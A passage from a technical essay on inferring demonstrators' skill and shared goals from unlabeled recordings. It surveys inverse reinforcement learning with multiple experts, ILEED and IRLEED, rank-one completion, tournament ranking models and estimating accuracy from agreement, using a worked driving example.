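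An analyst with a pool of drivers is in a better position than that study, whose respondents made at most eight choices each. With thousands of choices per driver, the analyst can estimate each driver's weights separately and check whether one driver's weights are a multiple of another's. If they are, a difference in rationality is enough to explain the difference between the two drivers. If they aren't, the drivers' tastes differ, and the data don't show how much of the remaining difference in the size of their weights comes from rationality.

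Even proportional weights can mislead when the model omits something the drivers care about. In *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, Hess and Train (2017) describe people with low scale as those whose choices look more random to the researcher only because they depend heavily on factors the researcher left out. They also show that a model that lets tastes be correlated only through scale will attribute any other correlation to scale. For example, households that respond strongly to rebates on efficient appliances tend to respond strongly to cheap financing too. A scale-only model would treat their choices as less random, although they may just care more about saving money.

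The same thing can happen with A and B. Suppose A cares only about time, while B cares about time and fuel. They are equally rational, so each driver's log-odds of taking the ring road are 0.22 per minute of benefit, as that driver values it. The ring road saves 10 minutes at junction 1 and 6.3 at junction 2, but it burns extra fuel, which for B cancels half the gain. B therefore takes it 75% and 67% of the time, as in the table above. A's log-odds are twice B's at both junctions, so the assumption of a shared goal passes the test, and an analyst who considers only time would wrongly conclude that B is half as rational as A.

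The mistake matters at other junctions. If a road saves five minutes and burns no extra fuel, A and B both choose it 75% of the time. If it saves five minutes but burns extra fuel that B considers as bad as a ten-minute delay, A chooses it 75% of the time and B 25%. A company that pays for the fuel should copy B in the second case. To detect the difference in goals, the analyst needs decisions in which the suspected second motive varies independently of the first. More observations at the original two junctions would not reveal it.

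Hess and Rose suggest other ways to separate scale from taste. One is to tie scale to something measurable about the person or the circumstances of the choice, and they cite Swait and Louviere (1993) as one study that did this. For drivers, the measurable factor might be fatigue. Hess and Rose warn that the estimated scale may still pick up effects other than the intended one. For example, a tired driver may well care more about getting home, which is a difference in taste. Another way is to bring in a second source of evidence that depends on scale but not on taste. Davis, Burton and Kragt mention an easier case, in which two known groups have the same preferences and differ only in how random their choices are. Researchers can then estimate the difference in randomness, but they have to assume the preferences are shared.

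### Learning the goal from several experts

If an analyst knew the reward function, they could calculate the drivers' ranking. Two papers study when several demonstrators are enough to identify the reward function.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study experts who maximise reward plus a bonus for varied actions, with the bonus weighted by λ, which corresponds to 1/β. One expert's behaviour leaves the potential described earlier undetermined, with one free number per state. A second expert with the same reward function and λ can resolve this if that expert acts in an environment with different dynamics or discounts the future differently. Rolland and colleagues prove that two such experts determine the reward function up to an added constant if and only if a matrix built from their transition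 probabilities and discount factors has rank 2S − 1, where S is the number of states. The analyst can compute this rank before collecting any demonstrations, but small errors in estimated transition probabilities can change it, so they derive a separate condition for that case.

The theorem rules out differences in skill, the differences that make a pool of demonstrators interesting. Two experts with the same reward, λ, environment and discount factor would behave identically, and the theorem lets experts differ only in where they act or how patient they are. An analyst who applied it to two drivers of different skill in the same town would have to attribute the difference in their driving to patience.

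The equations behind the theorem suggest a way to relax this. Suppose two drivers in a town of 100 states, with four actions in each state, have the same reward function and discount factor but different λs. Setting their two expressions for the reward equal gives 400 linear equations in 102 unknowns, which are the 100 differences between the drivers' state values and the two λs. Multiplying every unknown by the same number, even a negative one, keeps all the equations true, so scale and sign stay free, as they did at a single junction. Unless many of the equations are redundant, they fix the ratio of the λs. If the only solution is zero, the drivers don't share a goal. This extends the log-odds test to long tasks if the analyst knows the transition probabilities and the drivers plan as assumed.

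Rolland and colleagues also prove that no number of experts is enough to identify the reward function, even up to a constant, if some part of the state changes independently of the demonstrators' actions and the rest of the state. This applies to most driving data, because the weather changes in this way. An analyst can learn more by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of a few chosen features, such as time, fuel and jolts, which leaves far fewer unknowns. But if the list omits something the drivers care about, the fuel problem returns.

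*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) allows demonstrators of unequal skill, such as the professionals, test drivers and young talents on a racing team, and does not need the noisy-rational model. Instead, the analyst must know that one particular demonstrator is optimal and must have, for each of the others, an upper bound ξ on how far that demonstrator's expected total reward falls short of the optimum from any starting state.

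With this information, a weaker driver can help reveal the goal. The optimal driver's choices show that the roads they avoid are no better than the ones they take, but not how much worse those roads are. If another driver takes one of the avoided roads and still does nearly as well overall, that road cannot be much worse. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, so no policy can collect more than 10 in total. If a driver with ξ = 0.5 always takes the avoided road at some junction, choosing it once lowers the total reward by at most 0.5. If the driver takes it only one time in ten, and passes the junction just once, the loss could be as high as 5. Without the bound it could be as high as 10.

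So the most informative weaker driver behaves very differently from the best but performs almost as well. A driver who behaves exactly like the best adds no information. Poiani and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed can grow as the weaker drivers' choices become more random.

A team could get ξ from lap times, but lap times are a label, and an unlabeled pool has no equivalent. Without them, an analyst can always set ξ to 10, a bound that is certain to hold but rules out nothing, so the optimal driver's behaviour is the only constraint. Poiani and colleagues give an example with a single meaningful decision, in which the optimal driver takes one action and a second driver takes the other. Without a bound, the second driver's shortfall in that decision could be anything from 0 to 1, the full range the reward allows. The analyst then knows only that the second driver is no better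 than the first, which was already assumed.

Knowing which driver is optimal matters even more, because without that knowledge any of the five drivers could be the best, as in the amber-light example.

### Giving each demonstrator a private goal

Beliaev and Pedarsani's method, IRLEED, lets each demonstrator's goal differ a little from a common one. In its simplest form, the reward is a weighted sum of features with common weights θ. Demonstrator i pursues the weights θ + ε_i, where ε_i is a private bias, and chooses actions with a rationality parameter β_i that Beliaev and Pedarsani call *precision*. A demonstrator can therefore perform poorly because their goal is slightly off, because they choose actions erratically, or both.

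They show that the true θ is one of the values that make the recorded behaviour most probable, but they acknowledge that they have not proved the estimates unique and cannot guarantee recovering it. In their derivation, the probability of the behaviour depends only on the products β_i(θ + ε_i), so the analyst can choose any θ and any positive precisions β_i, then adjust the biases ε_i to keep the products the same.

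Suppose the features are time saved and fuel saved, and the fitted products are (4, 0) for A and (1, 1) for B. The true goal could be (4, 0), with A unbiased and B wrongly caring about fuel. It could also be (1, 1), with A wrongly ignoring fuel. Or the drivers might have no common goal, and everything each one wants is private. All three explanations predict the same recordings.

Beliaev and Pedarsani recognise the third problem and penalise large biases, assuming that each demonstrator's reward differs only slightly from the common one. With equal precisions, the penalty makes the common goal the average of the drivers' goals, which is (2.5, 0.5) in the example. This estimate is good if the biases cancel out across the pool but poor if most drivers share a bias. The penalty doesn't determine the precisions either. Doubling every precision while halving θ and every bias leaves the behaviour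 unchanged and makes the penalty smaller, so the result depends on where training starts and when it stops. Setting every bias to zero restores the shared goal, and therefore the ratios between the precisions.

The experiments mostly favour IRLEED, but their design helps it. In a set of small grid worlds, Beliaev and Pedarsani simulated five demonstrators at a time, across 121 combinations of precision and bias. IRLEED's policies did 30.3% better on average than those of standard inverse reinforcement learning, which treats all the recordings as the work of one expert and can only match the average demonstrator. But Beliaev and Pedarsani drew the biases from a distribution centred on zero, so the biases tended to cancel out. In Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, with three imprecise and biased demonstrators, offline IRLEED scored 1.34 times as much as the best of them, while the earlier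 method of Beliaev and colleagues, which doesn't model private biases, scored 0.84 times as much.

The Hopper experiment, in which a simulated one-legged robot learns to move, combined recordings from an expert, a half-trained policy and a barely trained one. IRLEED did better than the method it builds on, but both did worse than they had with the expert's recordings alone, so IRLEED hadn't fully filtered out the weaker demonstrators. All these results are scores for the learned policy, so they don't show whether the estimated precisions put the demonstrators in the right order.

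The experiment with human data shows why that order needs a separate test. Beliaev and Pedarsani combined recordings of a trained program with recordings of skilled human players for two Atari games. In Space Invaders the humans played better, averaging 1,801 points against the program's 1,285. But the policy IRLEED learned from the human recordings alone scored only 123, compared with 768 for the policy it learned from the program's recordings, because the human recordings came from web-browser screenshots with different colours and timing. A method that gave the humans less weight would have chosen its training data sensibly but ranked the players in the wrong order.

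## Check that the demonstrators met the same states

The tests for a shared goal compare drivers at the same junction, but the drivers in a pool may have no junction in common. Suppose A passes only an easy junction and B only a hard one, thousands of times each. Each junction has two roads, and the analyst assumes that the more popular road is the right one. A takes the popular road 95% of the time and B 70%. These figures again replace the success rates of the running example.

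A may look like the better driver only because A had the easier junction. If the two junctions are equally hard, A is much more skilled. If B's junction is hard enough that a driver like A would take the popular road only 70% of the time there, the two are equally skilled. B could even be more skilled. For example, roadworks that the recordings don't show might make the other road at B's junction quicker on 30% of mornings. A perfect driver there would then take the popular road 70% of the time, as B does, while a perfect driver at A's junction would always take it, which A doesn't. Recording more passes would make both percentages more precise, but all three explanations would still fit.

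A third demonstrator, C, passes both junctions and takes the popular road 95% of the time at the easy one and 70% at the hard one. C matches A at the easy junction and B at the hard one. If C's skill is the same at both, the junction must cause the drop, and it would cause the same drop in A. So A and B are equally skilled.

The conclusion assumes that skill carries over between states. But C may have learned to drive in the country, and the hard junction may be a city roundabout. If so, the 70% partly reflects C's weakness at roundabouts. A might manage 90% there, which would make A better than B. We can't tell from these four percentages whether C has this weakness.

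### From three drivers to a whole pool

To extend this reasoning, we measure how far each rate is above the 50% expected from random choice. A is 45 points above chance at the easy junction. We assume this excess is the driver's skill multiplied by the junction's *clarity*, meaning the excess a perfect driver would have there. The three drivers' excesses then form a table with two missing entries.

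| | Easy junction | Hard junction |
|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | ? |
| B | ? | 20 |
| C | 45 | 20 |

The ratio of A's excess to C's must be the same at both junctions, so A's missing entry is 45 × 20 / 45, or 20. The noisy-rational model gives a table of the same form, with log-odds instead of points, because each log-odds is a rationality parameter times a gap in value.

A table of such products is called a *rank-one matrix*. The known entries can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for each driver and each junction, and a line between a driver and a junction whenever the pool has recordings of that driver there. The graph is *connected* if one can travel along the lines from any dot to any other. Cosse and Demanet (2018), in *Stable rank one matrix completion is solved by two rounds*, state that if no entry is zero, the known entries determine the whole table if and only if the graph is connected.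 Skills and clarities are then determined up to one common factor, as Zhang, Dumitriu and Nie (2026) make explicit in *Rank One Completion for Higher Order Tensors*.

If the graph falls into separate parts, each part has its own free scaling factor. Suppose twenty drivers work only days and twenty only nights, and day states never match night states. The analyst can halve every night driver's skill and double the clarity of every night state without changing any predicted rate. Drivers can therefore be compared within each group but not across groups. *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization* (2008) adds that the signs in one part can flip independently of the rest. So if the analyst allows skills below chance, a hint about which day driver is better doesn't rule out reversing the order of the night drivers.

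For forty drivers and 100 junctions, a connected graph needs at least 139 of the 4,000 possible lines. With exactly 139, the model fits any nonzero entries perfectly, so the analyst can't test whether skill carries over. Each further line closes a loop, and *Matrix Completion for the Independence Model* (2014) shows that a table can be rank one only if its entries agree around every loop. Suppose D also passes both junctions, taking the popular road 85% and 80% of the time. The analyst would then predict that A takes the popular road at the hard junction 70% of the time based on C, but 89% based on D. Skill therefore fails to carry over for C, for D or for both.

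A line is useless if its entry is zero, so a junction where both roads are equally good links nobody, because everyone's excess there is zero. An entry close to zero makes an unreliable link. Suppose C took the popular road at the easy junction only 55% of the time. In 200 passes, C should choose it 110 times, but about one time in nine C will choose it 101 times or fewer by chance. At 101, C's excess appears to be 0.5 points instead of 5, and A's skill relative to B's comes out ten times too high. Cosse and Demanet use a tenfold error of this kind to argue against filling gaps one step at a time. They propose an optimisation method whose error stays proportional to the noise, but their guarantee includes a factor that would exceed 30 million for a table of this size, so it gives an analyst little reassurance.

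### The precedent in tournaments

Statisticians had the same problem when ranking players from match results. The Bradley–Terry model gives each player i a strength u_i, and the probability that i beats j is 1/(1 + exp(u_j − u_i)). Only differences between strengths affect this probability, so if two chess clubs never play each other, nobody can tell from the results which has the stronger players. One visitor who plays at both clubs can link them. A single ranking requires a connected graph of matches, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*.

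Ford's *Solution of a Ranking Problem from Binary Comparisons* (1957) establishes when the results of a finite set of matches give a single best-fitting set of strengths, and Han, Luo and Xu restate his answer in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026). Finite best-fitting strengths exist, and are unique up to adding the same constant to all of them, if and only if every way of dividing the players into two groups leaves each group with at least one win against the other. An unbeaten player breaks this condition, and the results fit better the stronger that player is assumed to be, so no finite strength fits best.

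A driver's pass through a junction is like a match against the junction, which the driver wins by taking the right road. If the log-odds of success equal the driver's skill minus the junction's difficulty, Ford's condition applies directly. A driver who never errs has no finite skill estimate, and two flawless drivers can't be ordered. The analyst can check who passed which junction before looking at anyone's choices but, as *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out, can check Ford's condition only afterwards. With unlimited data and no flawless or hopeless drivers, each driver both succeeds and fails at every junction they meet, so the two checks give the same answer.

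The tournament analogy is imperfect because an unlabeled pool doesn't record which road was right, whereas a tournament records who won. Tournament models also usually assume that the choice of opponents doesn't depend on the players' strengths, and Fang and colleagues warn that real data may violate this. A dispatcher who sends the best drivers to the hard junctions does no harm if the recordings describe those junctions fully. But if the best drivers are also sent out on icy mornings and the recordings omit the ice, drivers will seem to have met the same state when they haven't.

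Tournament theory also shows how much each link helps in comparing two players. Han and colleagues treat every match as a wire of equal resistance. Repeated matches between two players run in parallel and lower the resistance, while the steps of a chain run in series and add to it. Their bound on the error in comparing two players has one term that grows with the square root of the total resistance between them and another that reflects how poorly connected the whole graph of matches is.

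The chain from A to B behaves similarly. With 1,000 passes for each of the four known entries, the estimated ratio of A's skill to B's has a standard error of about 10%. If C has passed the hard junction only 20 times, the standard error rises to about 52%, and another million passes each by A and B would lower it only to about 51%. To get a better comparison, a company should send C, or anyone else who knows the easy junction, through the hard one.

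### Testing a pool for connection

When states repeat, the analyst can pick any driver, mark every junction that driver has passed, mark every driver who has passed any of those junctions, and repeat this until there is nothing new to mark. Drivers left unmarked belong to another part of the pool. A link between a driver and a junction should count only if the driver passed the junction often enough to give a reliable rate and that rate clearly differs from chance.

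The analyst should then remove each driver and each junction in turn and repeat the marking. If removing driver C splits the pool, every comparison across the split depends on C's skill carrying over from one side to the other. If several chains connect the same two drivers, the analyst can check whether the chains give consistent comparisons.

Driving states rarely repeat exactly, because speed, distance and traffic vary continuously, so whether two drivers met the same states depends on which states the analyst counts as the same. If the recordings contain ten measurements and the analyst divides each into five bands, there are almost ten million combinations. Recording a driver for 100 hours, sampled once a second, gives 360,000 moments, so two drivers may share few combinations even on similar roads. Wider bands make more states match, but some of the matches will group a dry road with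 a wet one.

Another option is to train a classifier to predict, from the state alone, which of two drivers was driving. Pan and colleagues, for a different purpose, train a classifier to predict the demonstrator from the state and action together. Leaving out the action makes this a test of overlap. If the classifier is nearly always right, the two drivers share hardly any states. If it does no better than chance, their states are alike, provided that the classifier is good enough to detect a difference. In between, the analyst can compare actions only in states where the classifier gives each driver at least, say, a 10% probability. Irrelevant details can spoil the test. A classifier trained on dashboard video may identify driver A by the bonnet of A's car and indicate no overlap, although both drivers met the same traffic.

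Comparing drivers only in states they all met excludes the emergencies caused by tailgating. The comparison can still count the tailgating itself if the recordings include distances between cars, because the tailgater closed the gap in ordinary traffic, which every driver meets.

A neural network that estimates skill will score every driver even if the pool is disconnected. Because it treats similar-looking states alike, the scores for A and B depend on how it extrapolates from one junction to the other. If the analyst retrains the network from several random starting points, and A and B change places while the fit stays equally good, the recordings don't determine their order. A stable order doesn't prove that the recordings determine it, because the network may extrapolate the same way every time.

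### How ILEED represents skill

Beliaev and colleagues call their method ILEED. It calculates a demonstrator's expertise in each state from two lists. Each state s has a list of numbers f(s), its *embedding*, which describes how much each of a few hidden skills matters there. Each demonstrator i has a matching list ω_i, which describes how good they are at each skill. The demonstrator's expertise in that state is

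r_i(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−f(s) · ω_i))

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. For a driver, one hidden skill might be merging onto a motorway and another might be parking. ILEED learns the lists from the recordings, so the skills have no names.

This number replaces r in the earlier formula, so all errors are uniform noise over the available actions. For continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel, ILEED divides the spread of the optimal policy's choices by r_i(s), so a demonstrator with r_i(s) = 0.5 varies twice as much as the optimal policy.

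The theory behind ILEED assumes that every demonstrator visits every state with nonzero probability. Every driver is then linked directly to every junction, so no chains are needed. Pan and colleagues describe the assumption as uniform coverage of states and say that it makes the expertise estimates prone to bias when data are sparse. In their comparison, ILEED did little better than plain cloning. Nonzero probability is a weaker requirement than uniform coverage, but this helps only when there is a great deal of data. If a driver reaches a state once in a million passes, most pools will contain no recording of that driver there.

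### Why several policies can fit

The ambiguity of scale described earlier remains even when the demonstrators' states overlap completely. If A takes the popular road at a two-way junction 90% of the time and B takes it 70% of the time, the optimal policy may take it 90% of the time, which gives A an expertise of 1 and B 0.5. It may also take that road every time, which gives A 0.8 and B 0.4. Any optimal rate in between also fits.

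Uniform noise gives each of k actions a probability of at least (1 − r)/k, which limits the range. A demonstrator's expertise r must be at least 1 minus k times the rate of their rarest action. A takes the less popular road 10% of the time, so A's expertise is at least 0.8. A demonstrator who never takes one of the actions must have an expertise of 1. This is reasonable if errors are uniform, but even a very bad driver never steers into the canal, and the formula would give that driver an expertise of 1.

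Beliaev and colleagues prove two general results about fitting this model. ILEED chooses the policy, embeddings and skills that make the recorded actions most probable, which is the same as minimizing its *loss*, the average negative log probability that the model gives to each recorded action. For any one demonstrator in any one state, the expected loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. The true policy, combined with the true embeddings and skills, predicts all of these probabilities correctly, so it reaches the lowest possible expected loss. This is one of the two results, Proposition 3.1. It doesn't rule out other policies reaching the same loss, and in the example both explanations have a loss of 0.468.

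Proposition 3.3 compares ILEED with behavioural cloning, which fits a single policy to everyone. Cloning's lowest loss is always higher than ILEED's unless all the demonstrators behave identically. In the example, cloning predicts 80% for both drivers and has a loss of 0.500. But ILEED's better fit doesn't confirm its skill estimates, because the false explanation beats cloning by exactly as much as the true one. A model that gave every driver a separate policy would also beat cloning.

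### How related states can fix the levels

Lemma 3.4 gives conditions under which only the true policy has the lowest loss, assuming the analyst knows the embeddings f(s). Any other explanation that fits equally well must give the same rates for every demonstrator in every state. Within one state, as before, it can differ only by multiplying everyone's expertise by the same factor. If each state requires skills that no other state requires, this factor can be chosen separately for each state and the ω_i adjusted to match.

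Rivals are harder to construct when the embeddings are *linearly dependent*, meaning that some state's embedding is a weighted sum of others. The expertise in that state then follows from the expertise in the others, so the factors must be consistent across these states for every demonstrator at once. Suppose two junctions depend on the same skill, but the second depends on it twice as strongly, so that the log-odds of a driver's expertise are twice as large there. The table shows what happens to a rival that raises everyone's expertise at the first junction by 20%.

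| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True expertise, junction 1 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| True expertise, junction 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Rival's expertise, junction 1 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| What the rival then implies, junction 2 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| Rival's figure divided by the true one, junction 2 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

The factors at the second junction differ between drivers, so no single change to the optimal policy there can make up for them, and the rival must predict at least some of the drivers' choices wrongly. The same happens with any factor other than 1 at the first junction. Each additional demonstrator adds another equation that a rival has to satisfy, which is why Beliaev and colleagues expect larger pools to help.

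Dependence isn't always enough to fix the expertise levels. If both junctions require the skill equally, a rival explanation can have everyone's expertise higher by the same factor at both, as long as nobody exceeds 1. The lemma therefore doesn't fix the levels when each demonstrator has the same expertise in every state. Beliaev and colleagues report using this single-expertise version in three of their four experiments, because letting expertise vary by state didn't improve performance.

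ILEED's worked example of a successful recovery relies on an action that neither demonstrator takes in one of the states. The example has three states, three actions and two demonstrators. The first state requires one skill, the third another, and the middle state both. Demonstrator 1 follows the optimal policy in the first two states and demonstrator 2 in the last two. Neither ever takes the first action in the middle state, so both must have expertise of practically 1 there. The log-odds of expertise in the middle state are the sum of the log-odds in the other two, and demonstrator 1 is weak in the third state, so demonstrator 1 must be practically perfect in the first. By the same argument, demonstrator 2 must be practically perfect in the third. ILEED recovers the optimal policy in all three states. Cloning averages the two demonstrators and takes the best action in the first state 60%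 of the time, while the optimal policy takes it 80% of the time.

An analyst rarely knows the embeddings, so ILEED has to learn them from the same recordings, sometimes with an extra training task of predicting the next state. The lemma doesn't cover learned embeddings. Even known embeddings don't make up for missing overlap. If A passes through only one junction and B only another, the analyst has to determine two optimal rates and two skills from just two observed rates.

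### How well ILEED recovered skill

There is little evidence about the skill estimates, since most of the experiments, including one with human operators of a robot arm, scored only the learned policy. The main exception is the test on human chess players, where the estimates put the five rating groups in the right order. A random ordering would do this one time in 120. However, the estimates for neighbouring groups differed by at most 0.0067 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the results have no margins of error. Beliaev and colleagues argue that a difference of a few percentage points in accuracy can correspond to a large difference in rating. The gaps between the groups are much smaller than that, although expertise and accuracy are different measures.

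The levels, all between 0.92 and 0.94, are also a poor measure of how good the players were. ILEED measures expertise against the policy it has learned, and that policy played badly. It lost an average of 3.27 pawns per move as scored by Stockfish, a strong chess program, compared with 4.00 for cloning and 12.30 for random moves. Beliaev and colleagues counted an unavoidable checkmate as 100 pawns, so a few disastrous moves account for much of the loss. Modeling mistakes as uniform noise may also help explain why the weakest group scored so high, since even weak players seldom choose moves at random.

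In Appendix C.3, Beliaev and colleagues tested ILEED in a grid world with moving obstacles, using simulated demonstrators whose errors followed ILEED's own noise model. They built two populations with the same average expertise. When expertise ranged from 0.05 to 0.95, ILEED made no ranking errors, and its policy earned an average reward of 0.86. When expertise ranged from 0.15 to 0.85, the ranking loss, which measures ordering errors, was 0.27 and the reward fell to 0.73. They take this as a sign that better rankings go with better policies, though two populations are limited evidence. The test also shows that ILEED can misorder demonstrators whose skills are far apart, even when their errors follow its noise model.

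In other simulations, ILEED identified a rare expert. Nine of ten demonstrators in the same grid world acted almost at random, and one was almost perfect. ILEED's policy earned 0.91, compared with 0.18 for cloning. This task suits ILEED because random errors are spread over all the actions, so only the expert's choices form a consistent pattern. If the other nine had shared a bad habit, their choices would have formed a consistent pattern too.

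The earlier experiment with three simulated specialists guaranteed overlap because Beliaev and colleagues let each specialist go on to the next task even after failing the one before. Without that rule, the specialist in the last task would rarely have reached it, and the pool might have contained few recordings of that task by the only demonstrator who could do it well. Real pools have no such rule, so a learner driver who stalls at the first roundabout leaves no recording of the motorway beyond it.

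Results also depended on where training began. In one set of tests, Beliaev and colleagues compared a single training run with the best-fitting of 20. The chance that ILEED's policy would beat the best demonstrator rose from 63% to 95% in a grid world with a strip of lava and from 11% to 29% in a grid world with obstacles, but stayed at zero in a grid world with a locked door. An analyst who fits the model only once may therefore get a poor policy even when the recordings contain enough information for a better one.

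Beliaev and colleagues list three limits. Some of the method's theoretical properties and predictive power depend on learning good state embeddings, which is hard when the demonstrators haven't explored all the states. They had not yet studied how estimated expertise relates to true expertise when expertise varies by state. And their model represents low skill only as more random action, so it cannot represent a driver who makes the same mistake every time.

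## Check that the demonstrators err independently

When several demonstrators met the same states, the analyst can use how often they agree as a substitute for an answer key. This requires their errors to be *independent*, meaning that one demonstrator's mistake in a state doesn't make another's mistake there more or less likely. This section uses the original running example, in which A is right in 90% of the states, B in 80% and C in 60%.

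### How agreement reveals accuracy

With only two actions to choose from, A and B agree when both are right or both are wrong. Both are right in 72% of the states (0.9 × 0.8) and both wrong in 2% (0.1 × 0.2), so they agree in 74%. By the same calculation, A and C agree in 58% and B and C in 56%.

The analyst must infer the accuracies from these three agreement rates alone. This is easier if both are put on a scale from −1 to 1. A demonstrator's *reliability* r is twice their accuracy minus 1, so r is 1 for someone who is always right, 0 for someone who guesses and −1 for someone who is always wrong. Similarly, let c be twice a pair's agreement rate minus 1.

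If each demonstrator scores +1 for a right choice and −1 for a wrong one, their average score is r. The product of two demonstrators' scores is +1 when they agree and −1 when they differ, so its average is c. If the demonstrators err independently, the average of the product equals the product of the averages, so c_AB = r_A × r_B, and the same holds for the other pairs.

In the example, c_AB is 0.48, c_AC is 0.16 and c_BC is 0.12. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third cancels B and C:

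r_A² = c_AB × c_AC / c_BC = 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64

So r_A is 0.8, which corresponds to an accuracy of 90%. The same steps give 0.6 for B and 0.2 for C, or accuracies of 80% and 60%.

Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, estimate each online worker's reliability by applying this formula to that worker and the two others whose answers are most strongly related to each other. They also prove a lower limit on the number of tasks any method needs, and their method comes within a constant and a logarithmic factor of it. The limit depends heavily on the second- and third-most reliable workers. If both become half as reliable, measuring everyone's reliability to a given precision takes about sixteen times as many tasks.

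In the running example, C is barely better than a guesser, so with 1,000 states, chance moves the estimate of A's accuracy by about 5 percentage points, compared with 1 point if the analyst had an answer key. The estimate of C's accuracy moves by only about 2 points, because it relies on the agreement between A and B, who are both good.

The accuracies can also be used to combine the demonstrators' choices. Bonald and Combes prove that the best guess at the right answer comes from a vote that weights each worker by ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)). This gives A a weight of 2.20, B 1.39 and C 0.41. A outvotes B and C together, so the best guess is always A's choice, which is right 90% of the time, compared with 88% for a simple majority vote.

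### When the accuracies are identifiable

Two demonstrators are too few to determine accuracy from agreement. If A and B agree 74% of the time, their accuracies could be 90% and 80%, 100% and 74%, or about 85% each. Adding a third demonstrator who guesses doesn't help, because a guesser agrees with everyone half the time. Bonald and Combes prove that the reliabilities are identifiable if at least three are nonzero and their sum is positive.

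The sum has to be positive because changing the sign of every reliability leaves every product the same. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) rules out this reversal by assuming instead that more than half of the classifiers are better than chance.

The two rules can disagree. Suppose A is right 90% of the time, and B and C 40% each. The reliabilities are 0.8, −0.2 and −0.2, which sum to 0.4, so Bonald and Combes's rule gives the correct answer. The majority rule gives the reversed answer, in which A is right 10% of the time and B and C 60% each. Neither rule is derived from the recordings, so an analyst who doubts both needs at least a few labels.

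The underlying model comes from Dawid and Skene's (1979) *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, which estimates how often individual observers make errors in patient records when nobody knows the patient's true response. The EM algorithm starts with estimates of the true answers, often from a majority vote, and scores each observer against them. It then revises the estimates, giving better observers more weight, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013) note in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* that the algorithm can settle on a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

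Parisi and colleagues instead use a table of covariances. The covariance of two classifiers measures how much their answers vary together beyond what their separate answer rates would produce by chance. Apart from the diagonal, which holds each classifier's covariance with itself, the table has rank one. It therefore gives each classifier a single number, and these numbers rank the classifiers by accuracy, though the ranking may be reversed.

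Agreement can overstate skill when demonstrators favour one action, so covariance matters. Two drivers who each brake at random 90% of the time agree in 82% of states, and the formula based on agreement would put both drivers' accuracy at 90%. Their covariance is zero, which correctly shows that neither knows when to brake. Parisi and colleagues measure performance by *balanced accuracy*, here the average of a driver's accuracy where braking is right and where driving on is right.

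With this correction, the covariances determine the balanced accuracies only up to a common factor, which depends on how often each action is right. If braking is right in 90% of states and this factor is ignored, a driver with a balanced accuracy of 90% appears to have one of 74%. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger show how to recover the factor from the choices of three classifiers at a time, provided that errors are independent within each group of three.

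*Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) proves a general result that covers this case. Two drivers choosing between two actions produce four combinations of choices, whose frequencies contain three free numbers, but there are five unknowns: two error rates for each driver and the share of states in which braking is right. With three drivers, there are seven free numbers and seven unknowns. Matching counts don't guarantee a unique solution, but the paper proves that three drivers are enough for almost all values of the unknowns, up to swapping the labels "right" and "wrong". The exceptions include cases where one of the three drivers is guessing.

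### When two demonstrators share their mistakes

Suppose A is right 90% of the time and errs independently of the others. B and C are each right only 60% of the time. They learned from the same instructor, so they usually make the same mistakes and agree with each other in 90% of states. A still agrees with each of them in 58%. The formula gives

r_A² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.80 = 0.032

which puts A's accuracy at about 59%. It puts B and C at about 95%. The best driver now looks like the worst, and more data would only make the wrong figures more precise.

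With only three demonstrators, the analyst can't check whether they err independently, because solving for the three accuracies uses all three agreement rates. The only possible warning is an impossible estimate, such as an accuracy of 107% for A if B and C tended to avoid each other's mistakes and agreed in 51% of states.

With a fourth demonstrator, the analyst can test whether errors are independent. The analyst can split the four into two pairs in three ways and, for each split, multiply c for one pair by c for the other. If all four err independently, each result equals the product of all four reliabilities, so the three results should match. Suppose D is right 70% of the time and errs independently of the others.

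| Pairs | Product if all four were independent | Product when B and C share mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| A with B, C with D | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| A with C, B with D | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| A with D, B with C | 0.013 | 0.256 |

The last row shows a problem with either A and D or B and C, but it doesn't show which pair. The analyst may suspect B and C, but the recordings also fit a town in which B and C err independently and are right about 95% of the time, while A is right 59% of the time, D is right 54% of the time, and A and D share mistakes. Both explanations predict the same frequency for every pattern of agreement among the four.

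Suppose we add another independent driver, E, who is right 80% of the time. Every set of four drivers that contains both B and C now fails the test, and every other set passes. This pattern would appear if A, D and E were the independent drivers, but it would also appear if B and C were the accurate ones and A, D and E all followed a single misleading habit, with accuracies of 59%, 54% and 57%. From the recordings, we can identify two standards of driving that agree in about 61% of states, one followed by A, D and E and the other by B and C, but we can't tell which standard is right.

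Trusting the larger group is an assumption, and group size doesn't always decide the outcome. Parisi and colleagues studied a *cartel*, a group of classifiers that all try to predict their own shared target instead of the truth. One cartel raises the rank of the covariance table from one to two. If the cartel's target is unrelated to the truth, their method ignores whichever side has the smaller sum of squared reliabilities, where the cartel members' reliabilities are measured against their own target.

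In their simulations, 67 honest classifiers had balanced accuracies spread evenly between 30% and 80%, and the other 33 formed a cartel. The method ranked the most accurate classifier first in at least 80% of runs. But the sum of squares for the 67 honest classifiers is only about 6.3, and ten cartel members who follow their target 90% of the time would outweigh them with a sum of 6.4. Every method in the simulations failed once the cartel became too large.

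### When everyone follows the same convention

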